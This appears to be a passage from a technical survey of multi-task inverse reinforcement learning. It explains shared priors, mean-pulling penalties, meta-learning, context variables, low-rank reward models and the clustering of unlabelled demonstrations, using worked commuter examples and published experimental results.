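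### A shared prior

Suppose a transport authority wants to know how much one traveller dislikes standing. Across all travellers the dislike averages 1, with a variance of 1. Each of her trips gives a noisy estimate of her own dislike, with a variance of 4, and her first trip suggests a value of 3. The best estimate weights each source of information by the inverse of its variance. After $n$ trips that average 3, it is

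$$\hat\theta=\frac{\frac{n}{4}\times 3+1\times 1}{\frac{n}{4}+1}.$$

After one trip the estimate is 1.4, so the authority treats her as a fairly typical traveller who may dislike crowds a little more than most. After sixteen trips it is 2.6, and her own behaviour counts four times as much as the average.

In practice the authority doesn't know the average or the variance and has to learn them from the same records. The hierarchical model of Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf does this with a *hyperprior*, a prior over the reward distribution that the tasks share. Bayesian inference then estimates this distribution and every task's reward together.

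Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf give two versions of the model. One assumes that each demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with an unknown temperature, an assumption they call "awkward and hard to justify". The other puts a prior on $\varepsilon$, the amount by which the demonstrator falls short of the best possible policy. The analyst first infers a range of plausible policies from the demonstrations. For each policy and each value of $\varepsilon$, she finds the rewards under which that policy is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal and weights them by the prior probability of $\varepsilon$. She therefore needs an opinion about how competent the demonstrator is, but not about the exact form of the mistakes.

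In a small test, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf divided ten demonstrations among one, two, five or ten tasks. The hierarchical model's advantage over plain imitation grew with the number of tasks. They also ran tests in randomly generated environments, with one 50-step demonstration per task. As they added tasks, a model that assumed the same reward function for every demonstration slowly got worse, while the hierarchical model's advantage increased.

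The drawback is that this takes a lot of computation. The simplest version of the algorithm guesses the rewards for all the tasks at once and weights the set by the product of the probabilities of all the demonstrations. With twenty tasks, a set that suits nineteen of them but fits the last badly gets almost no weight, so the algorithm wastes nearly all its computation. Better sampling methods help, but Gleave and Habryka judged the inference intractable even for environments with a moderate number of states.

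### Pulling each task towards the mean

Gleave and Habryka keep the idea of a shared average and drop the full Bayesian inference. They fit weights $\theta_i$ for each task $i$ by maximum causal entropy IRL, with a penalty for straying from the mean $\bar\theta$ of all the tasks' weights. The objective for each task is

$$\sum_{j}\log P\big(\tau_i^{(j)}\mid\theta_i\big)-\frac{\kappa}{2}\,\lVert\theta_i-\bar\theta\rVert^2,$$

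where $\tau_i^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th demonstration of the task. The penalty strength $\kappa$ is the inverse of the prior variance, so in the example of the traveller it would be 1. The algorithm recomputes $\bar\theta$ from the current estimates as it goes. Each step is the usual one, observed minus predicted feature totals, with an extra term $-\kappa(\theta_i-\bar\theta)$ that moves the weights back towards the mean.

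The loss printed in the paper adds the penalty instead of subtracting it, but the gradient printed below it has the right sign. That gradient also averages the feature totals over the demonstrations, so the pull towards the mean fades as data accumulate only if $\kappa$ is divided by the number of demonstrations.

The 2018 experiment used a 9×9 grid with squares of dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. The agent moved in its chosen direction 80% of the time and slipped sideways otherwise. Reward A favoured silver and was neutral about gold, reward B did the reverse, and reward A+B favoured both. The algorithm had no information about what each square contained, so it had to learn a separate reward for every square. It received 1,000 trajectories for each of two tasks and between 1 and 100 for the third, which was the target task.

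With the penalty, the algorithm found a near-optimal policy for the target in all five runs after two target trajectories. Separate fitting needed at least 50 even in its best run, and several runs still earned a negative total after 100. Merging the data from all three tasks worked for A+B, since behaviour that is good under A or B is also nearly optimal under A+B, but it never earned a positive total on A or on B. Without any target trajectories, every method failed on A and B. The penalty's large gain on the target also depended on 2,000 trajectories from two closely related tasks.

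The result also depended on $\kappa$. Gleave and Habryka tried 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and 0.1 gave the highest and most consistent performance when demonstrations were few. With a weak penalty, the estimate depends heavily on the target's few trajectories. The strong penalty also gave erratic results, which they attribute to the estimate relying too much on whichever trajectories the other tasks happened to contain. All three settings came close to optimal after 20 trajectories.

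Too strong a penalty amounts to assuming that people vary less than they do. If the authority sets the prior variance to 0.1 instead of 1, its estimate for the traveller who dislikes standing is 1.05 after one trip and only 1.57 after sixteen, and it would need 160 trips to reach 2.6. The model is therefore least accurate for people with unusual preferences and short records. A shared mean also misleads when people fall into distinct groups. If half the travellers hate crowds and the other half don't mind them, the penalty moves everyone's estimate towards an average that describes nobody.

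### Learning a starting point for a neural network

The penalty makes sense when each weight has a fixed meaning, such as how much someone dislikes a minute spent standing. It makes less sense for a neural network, where a small change in one parameter can alter the reward everywhere and a large change in another can have no effect. Gleave and Habryka therefore tried *meta-learning*, which uses many tasks to find initial parameters from which a network can learn a new task quickly.

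They combined it with adversarial IRL, a method that Justin Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018 for environments too large for exact planning. Adversarial IRL trains two networks against each other. A *discriminator* estimates whether a given step came from the demonstrator or from the learner's policy, using the formula

$$D(s,a)=\frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a)+\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

Training the discriminator adjusts $f$, which serves as the reward. The policy then trains on that reward and becomes harder to distinguish from the demonstrator. The method needs a simulator where the policy can act, but no hand-written dynamics or features.

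The meta-learning method is called Reptile, and its loop is short:

1. Start with reward-network parameters $\phi$.
2. Pick a task and run several steps of adversarial IRL on its demonstrations, starting from $\phi$, to get new parameters $\theta$.
3. Move $\phi$ part of the way towards $\theta$ and return to step 2 with another task.

After many rounds, $\phi$ should be close to good parameters for all the tasks. For a new task, the analyst starts from $\phi$ and runs adversarial IRL on the few demonstrations available.

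Gleave and Habryka tested this on a simulated car in a valley with a flag on each of two peaks. Reaching the goal flag earned 100 points and touching the decoy lost 100. In one version, the goal was always on the left in one task and on the right in the other. Ordinary adversarial IRL and the meta-learned version both found near-optimal solutions, so meta-learning added little. In the harder version, the goal was the red flag in one task and the blue flag in the other, and the flags switched sides at random between episodes. Ordinary adversarial IRL could not reliably find a good solution even with 100 demonstrations, and the meta-learned version failed as well. Reptile can find a good starting point only if the learning in step 2 makes steady progress.

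They explain this by pointing out that the demonstrator's behaviour in the harder version had two modes, because the car sometimes had to go left and sometimes right. Adversarial IRL seemed to work only when one kind of trajectory was best. They conjecture that this is related to *mode collapse*, in which a generative adversarial network learns to produce only some of the kinds of example in its training data. Adversarial IRL borrows its structure from these image-generating systems. They also found that a fresh policy trained on the learned reward failed from most starting points, even when the policy trained alongside that reward did well.

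### Inferring the task from one demonstration

Fine-tuning a whole network on one or two demonstrations is an indirect way to specify a task. If tasks differ only in where the goal is, a couple of coordinates would be enough. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) represents each task with a *context variable* $m$, a short list of numbers. Its method, PEMIRL, trains three networks together: one that infers $m$ from a demonstration, a reward $f(s,a,m)$, and a policy $\pi(a\mid s,m)$. PEMIRL doesn't need task labels during training, though it can use data that have them.

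Each round of training begins with a demonstration, from which the inference network produces a value of $m$. The policy acts with that value fixed, and adversarial IRL updates the reward and the policy as before. But nothing so far prevents the reward network from ignoring $m$ and settling on one average reward for all tasks. Yu and colleagues therefore add a term to the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(m\mid\tau)\big],$$

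where $q$ is the inference network and $\tau$ is a trajectory that an agent with the reward $f(\cdot,\cdot,m)$ would produce. Suppose there are two equally common tasks, going left and going right. If the reward ignores $m$, the trajectory contains no clue about it, and the term can be no higher than $\log 0.5$, or −0.69. If the reward makes the agent go left for one value and right for the other, the term can rise to 0. Raising it increases the *mutual information* between the context variable and the behaviour, which measures how much each reveals about the other.

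After training, one demonstration of a new task is enough to produce a value of $m$ and the corresponding reward. In four simulated control problems, the resulting policies did about as well as the best imitation methods, which do not produce a usable reward. The more informative test changed the dynamics after the demonstration. In one environment, Yu and colleagues moved a barrier so that the demonstrated route to the goal no longer worked. In the other, they shortened and disabled two legs of a four-legged "ant" that had to walk in the demonstrated direction. The scores below are average total rewards, so higher is better.

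| | Moved barrier | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| PEMIRL's original policy | −28.9 | −46.8 |
| New policy trained on PEMIRL's reward | −9.0 | 152.6 |
| New policy trained on ordinary adversarial IRL's reward | −29.1 | −76.2 |
| Expert | −5.4 | 331.2 |

PEMIRL's policy failed in both changed environments, but a new policy trained on its reward nearly matched the expert in the maze and earned almost half the expert's score with the ant. This is direct evidence that a reward can transfer where a policy does not. However, the tasks differ in simple ways, such as the position of a goal or the direction of travel, and a single demonstration provides much less information about a person with many competing aims. Part of the derivation also assumes that the outcomes of actions are deterministic.

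*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) extends the approach to very large populations, where the reward also depends on how the population is distributed over the states. Like PEMIRL, the method works without access to task labels, task frequencies or the dynamics.

PEMIRL needs a simulator for every training task, which is expensive and sometimes impossible. A company may have recordings of a robot cleaning a hundred homes but be unable to rebuild those homes. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, study the case where the learner has plenty of demonstrations of related tasks but can practise only on the target task. Their method, MPG, gives the agent the reward

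$$d(s,a)+\beta\,\big[p(s)-p(s')\big].$$

Here $d$ is the output of a discriminator that takes a demonstration of any task and classifies whether a step belongs to expert behaviour on that task. Because it learns from the demonstrations of all the tasks, it can recognise good behaviour in situations that the few target demonstrations don't include. The function $p$ estimates how many steps the agent is from a state that an expert would visit, so the second term rewards the agent for moving back towards such states.

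Across nine simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, MPG averaged a success rate of 81.2%, and PEMIRL 11.0%. Liu and Zhang attribute PEMIRL's score to the demands of meta-training under the fixed training budget that every method had. PEMIRL spreads that budget over many tasks to adapt quickly to any of them, but only performance on the target task counted here. The best competitor, an imitation method that learned no reward, averaged 40.7%. MPG improved when the related demonstrations covered four block-stacking tasks instead of two, but going from four to eight made little further difference.

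These figures measure how well a robot does a task, not whether the method found the demonstrator's reward. Apart from the discount factor, MPG's second term has the form of potential shaping, with $-\beta p$ as the potential. It helps the agent learn faster and has little effect on which behaviour is best, but it adds no information about what the demonstrator wanted.

### Separating a shared reward from the task

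Often the analyst knows what each demonstrator was trying to do and wants to learn the unstated standards that apply to every task. A household robot can check whether it has taken out the rubbish. It is much harder to write down that it should also handle glasses gently, save electricity and close cupboard doors. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, write the reward for task $t$ as

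$$r_t=\bar r_t+r_{\text{CS}},$$

with a known task reward $\bar r_t$ and an unknown "common-sense" reward $r_{\text{CS}}$ that all tasks share. Repeated IRL uses the same decomposition but chooses or receives its tasks one at a time. Here the analyst has a fixed set of demonstrations and uses adversarial IRL, with a separate policy for each task and one network for $r_{\text{CS}}$ inside every discriminator.

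Glazer and colleagues ran their experiments in Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They invented two simple common-sense rewards, both unrelated to the task itself, so that they could check the inferred rewards against known ones. One penalised hand speeds above or below a target, and the other penalised motor commands that were larger or smaller than a target size.

They first learned the speed reward from 60,000 demonstrations of a single task, which was to reach a point behind a wall. The policy trained during IRL learned to move at the right speed. But a new agent, trained from scratch on the learned reward and the known task reward, did not, even on the same task with the same target. The correlation between the learned and the true common-sense reward was only 0.18.

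Potential shaping cannot explain this failure, because the dynamics had not changed. The failure comes from what the demonstrations cover and how the network is trained. All demonstrations of a task follow much the same path, so the network can tell expert from learner by the path without representing speed. Towards the end of training, the network compares the expert only with a policy that behaves almost identically, so its output may be useless to an untrained agent. Glazer and colleagues note that training a reward and a policy together does not guarantee that the final reward will work for a new agent. Gleave and Habryka had found the same problem with new policies six years earlier.

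More varied demonstrations helped the learned reward transfer to new targets for the same task, but not to other tasks. With demonstrations of five different targets for one task, new agents reached 82–93% of the target speed on a new target for that task, but only 20–50% on other tasks. In a later test, an agent with no common-sense reward reached about 40% of the target speed, so the learned reward was of little use outside its own task.

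Glazer and colleagues then used six tasks with five targets each and tested the learned reward on a task that was not among them. The new agent completed the task 98.9% of the time, and its hand moved at an average speed of 0.69, compared with 0.81 for the expert and 0.32 for an agent with only the task reward. The correlation with the true speed reward rose to 0.88, and the correlation for the reward on motor commands was 0.81. The arm's path and the objects it touches change across the six tasks but its speed does not, so the shared network can use speed to recognise the expert in all of them.

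Knowing the task rewards was also essential. When adversarial IRL had to learn the entire reward from several tasks at once, the agent succeeded only 67.5% of the time and moved at a speed of 0.11, even though its training data also included expert demonstrations of the test task. Without known task rewards, the network has to represent conflicting goals with a single reward.

The method suits cases where someone can write down the goal and several people have demonstrated different goals while following the same standards. The two rewards in these experiments were about as simple as such standards can be. Standards like closing a cupboard or not breaking a fragile glass matter only in particular situations, so the network could learn them only if the training tasks included those situations.

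### People who differ in a few ways

A shared mean allows people to differ in any direction but assumes that the differences are small, whereas a low-rank model allows large differences but only in a few directions. For example, commuters might vary widely in how much they care about speed, cost and crowding, and hardly at all in anything else. Observing how a passenger trades these off in one part of the network can then reveal much about her likely choices in another.

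Tran and colleagues apply this idea to the *logits* of the observed policies. A logit is the logarithm of the probability of an action divided by the probability of a fixed reference action. Suppose two commuters choose between a train and a bus at each of two stations, with the bus as the reference:

| | Station 1 | Station 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First commuter | 1 | 2 |
| Second commuter | 2 | not observed |

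If the table has rank one, each row is a multiple of the same pattern. The second commuter's logit at station 1 is twice the first commuter's, so the same must hold at station 2. The missing entry is therefore 4, and she would take the train there 98% of the time. Now suppose the first commuter's logits are 0 and 2, and the second commuter's logit at station 1 is also 0. Any multiple of 0 is 0, so her behaviour at station 1 doesn't determine what multiple of the first commuter's row hers is, and the missing entry could be anything.

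With $k$ patterns instead of one, the logit of task $i$ for action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\Theta_{i,(s,a)}=\sum_{j=1}^{k}W_{ij}\,\phi_j(s,a).$$

The patterns $\phi_j$ are the same for everyone, and the *loadings* $W_{ij}$ say how strongly each pattern appears in person $i$'s choices. The algorithm has two stages:

1. Fit the patterns and loadings together by maximum likelihood, using everyone's observed choices and a penalty that keeps both small.
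2. Convert each pattern into a reward by solving a planning equation for it, then add up the $k$ converted patterns using each person's loadings.

The second stage works because the formula that turns a policy into a reward is linear in the logarithm of the policy, apart from a fixed offset. The slow part of the computation has to run only $k$ times, however many passengers there are, and adding a passenger requires only $k$ new loadings.

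Because planning is nonlinear, the logits can have a higher rank than the rewards. For example, rewards built from four features can lead to policies that need more than four patterns. Tran and colleagues prefer to assume that the logits are low rank, partly because an analyst can test this on observed choices, whereas nobody observes rewards. In their tests, using too few patterns made the results gradually worse, and using too many did little harm.

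#### What the data must cover

No one person needs to visit every state, but the people who do visit a state must between them reveal all $k$ patterns there. Suppose commuters differ in how much they care about cost and crowding, and everyone who uses a certain station is indifferent to cost. More trips by the same people will never show how a cost-conscious passenger would behave there. Each person must also visit enough different states to reveal all of her own loadings. The example with zeros failed this requirement.

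Tran and colleagues tested this by removing, for selected states, observations of the tasks that contributed most to one direction in the loadings. As a control, they removed the same number of observations without targeting that direction. The error grew mainly in the targeted direction, so the loss of variety increased the error beyond what the smaller sample explained.

Their guarantee requires somewhat more than a unique way to fill in the table. It covers a version of the first stage that does not fix $k$ and instead penalises the *nuclear norm*, the sum of the logit matrix's singular values, which tends to favour matrices of low rank. In the first commuter table, the nuclear norm is 5 if the missing entry is 4, and 4 if the missing entry is 1. This version would therefore fill in 1, even with perfect data on the other three entries. The formal coverage condition rules out such cases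 by requiring that every error the penalised estimate could make would also show up in the observed data. In an example from Tran and colleagues that meets the condition despite a gap, the first person's logits are a positive number and 0, the second person's are 0 and unobserved, and the missing entry has to be 0. When the condition holds, the error falls with the square root of the number of observations. The practical algorithm fixes $k$ and, with a light penalty, would put a number close to 4 in the commuter table.

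#### The normalisation and the shortcut

Pooling cannot distinguish between rewards that differ by potential shaping, so Tran and colleagues add an assumption. For each state, they fix in advance a weighted average of the reward over the actions, and in their experiments they set the unweighted average to zero. This resembles economists' practice of fixing the reward of one action and carries the same risk of wrong predictions under new dynamics. The experiments do not test this risk, because they normalised the true rewards in the same way.

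The speed of the second stage also relies on a shortcut. The log-probability of an action is its logit minus a normalising term that makes the probabilities in each state sum to one. That term is not linear in the loadings, so an exact calculation requires solving a separate planning problem for every person. The practical algorithm leaves the term out. This can affect the recovered reward, even though the term is only one number per state, because different actions lead to different states. The guarantees cover the exact calculation, but the main experiments all use the shortcut.

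Tran and colleagues compared the two in 12 combinations of environment, amount of data and type of state. Each was better in five, and there was no clear difference in the other two. With five to eight tasks, the exact version took 1.1 to 1.9 times as long as the shortcut, and its disadvantage grows with the number of people.

#### Results in simulation

The experiments used three synthetic environments: a grid of four rooms with coloured objects to collect, a motorway, and a recommendation system whose users tire of topics they have seen too often. In each, the demonstrators' rewards depended on four hidden features, and the algorithm used four patterns. The researchers measured the correlation between the recovered and true rewards in states that a given demonstrator had never visited but others had. The results below are for 128 tasks, with 500 observed decisions for each.

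| | Low-rank pooling | Separate fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Four rooms | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Recommendations | 0.78 | 0.18 |

The gap between pooling and separate fitting was widest when data were scarce. With 100 decisions per task on the motorway, pooling reached a correlation of 0.84, while separate fitting reached −0.10, slightly worse than guessing. With 10,000 decisions per task, separate fitting did almost as well as pooling on the motorway, where each driver eventually meets most situations. It still did worse in the other two environments, because some demonstrators keep avoiding the same states no matter how many decisions are recorded.

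The low-rank method's computing time grew roughly as $N^{0.21}$, where $N$ is the number of tasks. Going from 8 to 128 tasks therefore multiplied it by about 1.8, compared with about 16 for separate fitting. At 128 tasks, the low-rank method was about 13 times faster than separate fitting on the motorway, 6 times faster in the four rooms and 4 times faster for recommendations.

Tran and colleagues tested transfer only in the recommendation system, by making each user's favourite topic appear less often, which pushed users towards items they had rarely chosen. The low-rank method's performance stayed about the same as users spent more time in unfamiliar states. The performance of the two competing methods that also recovered rewards fell by about 17 percentage points for every extra tenth of the time spent there. In the other two environments, plausible changes to the dynamics did not take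 the agents far enough from familiar states to make a useful test.

All of these simulated people differed in four ways because the researchers built them to. Nobody has yet shown how many patterns it takes to describe real commuters or viewers, and Tran and colleagues leave tests on real behaviour to future work. An analyst with real records can hide some of each person's choices, fit the model to the rest, and see how many patterns best predict the hidden choices. This check works only in states where the person has been observed. If a passenger avoids a station for a reason that no other passenger shares, the model will still fill in her choices there from other people's, and the check will not reveal the error.

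## Sorting demonstrations when the tasks are not labelled

Without card numbers, a transport authority has to infer both the reward functions and which trips share the same one. Solving either problem would make the other easy. The authority could fit a reward function to each group of trips if it knew the groups, or match each trip to the reward function that explains it best if it knew the functions.

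Most methods infer the groups and the rewards together, because fitting a reward to each trip separately and then grouping similar rewards can produce the wrong groups. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, advise against the separate approach because a single trajectory may contain too little data to determine a reward. Potential shaping makes the problem worse, since two trips by the same person can yield rewards that look different but imply the same behaviour.

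### Alternating between groups and rewards

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, use *expectation-maximisation* (EM), a standard way to fit a model when some data are missing. Here the missing data are the labels. The analyst chooses the number of groups $K$, and the algorithm then runs a loop:

1. Start with random reward weights $\theta_k$ and a random share $\rho_k$ for each group.
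2. For each trajectory $\tau_i$, compute the probability that it belongs to group $k$:

$$z_{ik}=\frac{\rho_k\prod_{(s,a)\in\tau_i}\pi_{\theta_k}(a\mid s)}{\sum_{j}\rho_j\prod_{(s,a)\in\tau_i}\pi_{\theta_j}(a\mid s)}.$$

3. Set each $\rho_k$ to the average of $z_{ik}$ over all trajectories. Refit each $\theta_k$ by maximum likelihood, counting trajectory $i$ with weight $z_{ik}$, and return to step 2.

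Suppose a trip has probability 0.02 under the first group's reward and 0.005 under the second's, and each group accounts for half the trips. Multiplying by these shares gives 0.01 and 0.0025, and scaling the results to sum to one gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. In the next refit, the trip counts as four-fifths of a demonstration for the first group and one-fifth for the second. If the first group accounted for a fifth of the trips, both weights would be 0.5, because its smaller share would exactly offset the trip's higher probability under its reward.

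The weights become extreme as trajectories get longer. If each action is 1.2 times as probable under the first reward as under the second, the odds after 20 steps are about 38 to 1. The algorithm can therefore assign long trajectories to a reward with near certainty while both rewards are still poor guesses. It then refits the rewards to those assignments, which makes the assignments look even better.

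Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested the method on a small grid with puddles between the start and the goal. One expert avoided the puddles and the other ignored them. The algorithm received twelve unlabelled trajectories and could use up to five groups. After the first round, it gave one ambiguous trajectory a 0.3 probability of coming from the puddle-avoider. By the end, it had separated the two experts and returned two distinct policies plus three copies. Such copies do little harm if the analyst spots them by comparing the groups' policies rather than their reward weights, since different weights can produce the same policy.

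In another test, a person drove a simulated car in four styles, from careful to deliberately hitting all the other cars. The algorithm then received a new recording in one of these styles. It averaged the groups' rewards, weighted by the probability that the recording came from each group, and planned for that average. Expected total reward is linear in the reward function, so planning for the average gives the best policy on average when the true group is uncertain. This policy scored higher than policies learned from the new recording alone or from all the recordings treated as a single driver's.

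### Results that depend on the starting guess

EM improves its answer step by step, so it can stop at a grouping that no small change improves, even if a very different one would be much better. Choi and Kim show how serious this can be in a simulation of three drivers on a motorway, with three trajectories of 40 steps each. They measured the value lost by acting on the recovered reward instead of the true one.

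| | Average loss | Groups found |
|---|---|---|
| Separate fit for each trajectory | 0.52 | n/a |
| EM, at most 3 groups | 4.53 | 2.2 |
| EM, at most 6 groups | 0.89 | 3.1 |
| Dirichlet process | 0.35 | 3.3 |

When EM had the correct number of groups, it did far worse than no grouping, because it often merged drivers who wanted different things. Extra groups helped, probably because they gave the algorithm more chances to start near each driver's reward. In a harder test, four people with different styles each played the video game *Mario Bros* three times. EM still mixed up the players after 100 restarts.

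EM's result depends on its starting guess, so analysts usually run it from many guesses and keep the run that makes the demonstrations most probable. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) instead clusters the demonstrations by their features and starts EM from those clusters. With either approach, an analyst should check how often different runs put the same trajectories together. If two runs fit almost equally well but group the trajectories differently, the data do not determine the groups.

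### Letting the number of groups grow

Choi and Kim's method, in the last row of the table, does not need the number of groups in advance. It uses a *Dirichlet process* as a prior over all the ways of grouping the trajectories. Under this prior, each trajectory joins an existing group with probability proportional to the number of trajectories already in it, or starts a new group with probability proportional to a *concentration* setting $\alpha$.

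Suppose nine trips form one group of six and one of three. With $\alpha=1$, the tenth trip joins the larger group with probability 0.6, joins the smaller with probability 0.3, and starts a new one with probability 0.1. With $\alpha=5$, the probability that it starts a new group is 5/14, or about 0.36. Before the model is fitted to any behaviour, $\alpha=1$ implies an average of about 5 groups among 100 trajectories and between 7 and 8 among 1,000. With $\alpha=5$, the average for 100 trajectories is about 16.

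The algorithm combines this prior with the demonstrations by proposing to move trajectories between groups. It picks a group for a trajectory using the probabilities above, and if the group is new, it draws a reward for it at random. If the trajectory is more likely under the proposed reward than under its current one, it always moves. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the proposed likelihood divided by the current one, so the trip with likelihoods 0.02 and 0.005 would move to the worse group a quarter of the time. Between these moves, the algorithm adjusts each group's reward. Because it sometimes accepts a worse grouping, it can get out of groupings where EM would get stuck. It also returns many sampled groupings, which show how uncertain the number of groups is.

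The prior favours large groups, so it gives poor results for people with unusual preferences and short records, as too strong a pull towards the mean does. If 99 trips are in one group and $\alpha=1$, the prior odds against the hundredth trip having its own group are 99 to 1. Repeating the analysis with several values of $\alpha$ shows which groups depend on the value chosen.

In the *Mario Bros* test, the Dirichlet process method found five groups for the four players. Choi and Kim count one error, a coin collector's game that the algorithm grouped with the all-round expert's games. The algorithm also split another player's three games between two groups. That player liked killing enemies, and both groups had the same positive reward for it. Both also had a negative reward for collecting coins, −1.00 in one and −0.42 in the other. With only three games, that difference could easily be chance.

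*Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (Arora, Banerjee and Doshi, 2020) combines Dirichlet process clustering with maximum-entropy IRL. Each group's reward must reproduce the feature totals of that group's demonstrations, and the objective penalises the entropy of the group sizes. This penalty favours fewer groups, because two equal groups have an entropy of 0.69 and a single group has an entropy of 0.

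They applied their method to sorting onions. At a processing shed, they had seen workers either pick up and inspect single onions or roll many to check them quickly. They simulated both techniques with a robot arm, and their method found two groups in most runs and one in a few. From 12 blemished onions, the simulated expert removed four by careful inspection and eight by rolling. The learned versions removed three by inspection and six by rolling, compared with two and five for Choi and Kim's method. The careful version sometimes got stuck picking up and putting down the same onion.

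Both techniques are for removing blemished onions. They have different rewards in this model partly because one feature is whether an action checks several onions at once. An analyst may therefore find one reward or two, depending on whether the features describe results or methods.

### Grouping by behaviour first

The difference between purpose and technique matters even more when an algorithm groups trajectories by how they look. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this before fitting any reward. Their method, CoMI-IRL, has three stages:

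1. Train a neural network to summarise each trajectory as a list of numbers. The training passes each trajectory through the network twice, with random parts of the network switched off, and rewards summaries that are close for the same trajectory and far apart for different ones.
2. Link each trajectory to those with the most similar summaries, and divide the resulting graph into closely connected groups. This stage does not need the number of groups in advance.
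3. Fit a reward to each group with a single-task method such as adversarial IRL.

An analyst can inspect the groups before stage 3, which makes it easier to tell whether a poor result comes from the grouping or from the reward learning.

Mone and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots, with 100 demonstrations per task. Reacher and Pusher had six tasks each, and the other robots had three each: moving forwards, moving backwards and staying balanced. The main baseline was Ess-InfoGAIL, which learns the groups and the behaviour together and must be given the number of groups and a few labelled demonstrations. Another baseline applied k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to the raw trajectories. The scores below measure how well the groups match the true tasks, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match.

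| | Reacher | Pusher | Walker | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMI-IRL | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL, correct number | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL, 12 groups | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| k-means, correct number | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The Pusher and Hopper demonstrations were easy to sort, since k-means also sorted them perfectly when it had the right number of groups. CoMI-IRL's advantage was clearest on the other three robots and when the baselines had the wrong number of groups.

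The learned rewards could be inaccurate even when the demonstrations were grouped perfectly. On Hopper, CoMI-IRL's best rewards had an average distance of 0.56 from the true ones, where 0 means equivalent. Ess-InfoGAIL's best average was 0.68.

On Reacher, where a jointed arm reaches for one of six targets, CoMI-IRL found twelve groups because it split the demonstrations for each target by which way the elbow bent. The true reward depended only on the fingertip's distance from the target, so this split each task in two. Mone and colleagues present the split as an advantage, because a user can then choose the elbow position. However, each resulting reward penalised the other elbow position, and the rewards' average distance from the true reward was 0.71, compared with 0.62 for Ess-InfoGAIL with six groups. Combining the rewards by taking the largest value reduced the distance to 0.54.

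Different starting points can lead an algorithm to split one task into two. Two commuters who work in the same building but live at opposite ends of the line pass through almost none of the same stations. An algorithm that compares their trips may separate them, although a single reward for reaching the office explains both. An analyst should suspect this whenever groups differ mainly in where their trajectories begin. A good test is to fit one reward to both groups. If it fits almost as well as separate rewards, there is no evidence of two rewards. The reverse mistake, grouping different tasks together, is harder to find. If two people make identical trips for different reasons, no method can tell them apart using those trips alone.

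### Different rewards or different consistency

People with the same reward can also end up in different groups because some choose more consistently than others. Suppose the train's reward is 1 higher than the bus's for each of two commuters. The first has a temperature of 0.5 and takes the train 88% of the time, and the second has a temperature of 2 and takes it 62% of the time. A mixture model that fixes everyone's temperature at 1 can match both commuters' choices only by giving them different rewards, with the train worth 2 more than the bus to the first and 0.5 more to the second. An analyst might conclude that the first commuter cares four times as much about taking the train as the second.

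*TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) combines $K$ rewards with $H$ temperatures, so each trajectory comes from one of $K\times H$ pairs. By convention, every reward is put on the same scale, so two rewards that differ only by a positive multiple count as one reward at two temperatures. A mixture with one temperature and $K\times H$ freely scaled rewards could produce the same behaviour, but it would have many more parameters to estimate and would not show which groups share a reward.

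Zhu and colleagues applied the model to 140 autumn migrations by 79 white storks and found four rewards and three temperatures. Younger birds were more likely to belong to a group that migrated south-west, and older birds to a group that stayed in the north. The mixture has no term for age, so this pattern is some evidence that the groups reflect a real difference. The researchers note that the pattern fits the hypothesis that older, dominant birds can secure local food while younger ones have to leave.

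The temperatures are harder to interpret. Birds with higher temperatures changed direction more and tended to be further ahead on the route. This fits earlier research in which the birds in front searched for rising air and the others followed them. If so, the leaders' irregular paths were purposeful, and the model treats them as random only because it leaves out air currents.

### Rewards that change during a demonstration

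All the methods so far assume that the reward stays the same throughout a trajectory. This assumption fails when a thirsty mouse finds water and then heads home, because its goal changes along the way. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) proposed dividing the individual observations into small groups, each with a simple reward. More recent methods also model when the reward changes.

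Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, apply EM to individual steps. In their method, PRISM, the probability that reward $k$ was active at step $t$ is

$$P(z_t=k)\propto f_t(k)\,\pi_{r_k}(a_t\mid s_t).$$

This is the earlier EM formula for a single action, with the fixed share $\rho_k$ replaced by a share $f_t(k)$ that changes over time. A recurrent neural network computes these shares from a running summary of the trajectory. Some earlier methods assumed that the next reward depends only on the current one, so they could not represent gradual processes such as growing thirst. Another method added recent history to the state, but even two steps of history turn 127 locations into 16,129 states.

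Sheng and colleagues first simulated an agent that became more likely to give up on its goal each time it hit a barrier. PRISM predicted the agent's actions best. They write that PRISM also had the lowest value error for both rewards, but their figures show this only for the "give up" reward. For the "reach the goal" reward, PRISM had an error of 2.40, compared with 2.06 for a method that fitted one reward to all the data.

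The researchers then tested PRISM on recordings of ten thirsty mice that explored a dark labyrinth for seven hours. The mice could drink at one location, at most once every 90 seconds. With three rewards, PRISM's average log-probability for held-out moves was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL, the method that adds history to the state. These values correspond to typical probabilities of 52% and 48% for the mouse's actual move. The researchers interpret the three rewards as seeking water, going home and exploring, and changes between them coincided with visits to the water and the entrance.

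However, the network's input at each step includes the action taken at that step. If the held-out scores use the same input, the network can favour whichever reward makes that action most probable. This would inflate the scores, and more so as the number of rewards grows.

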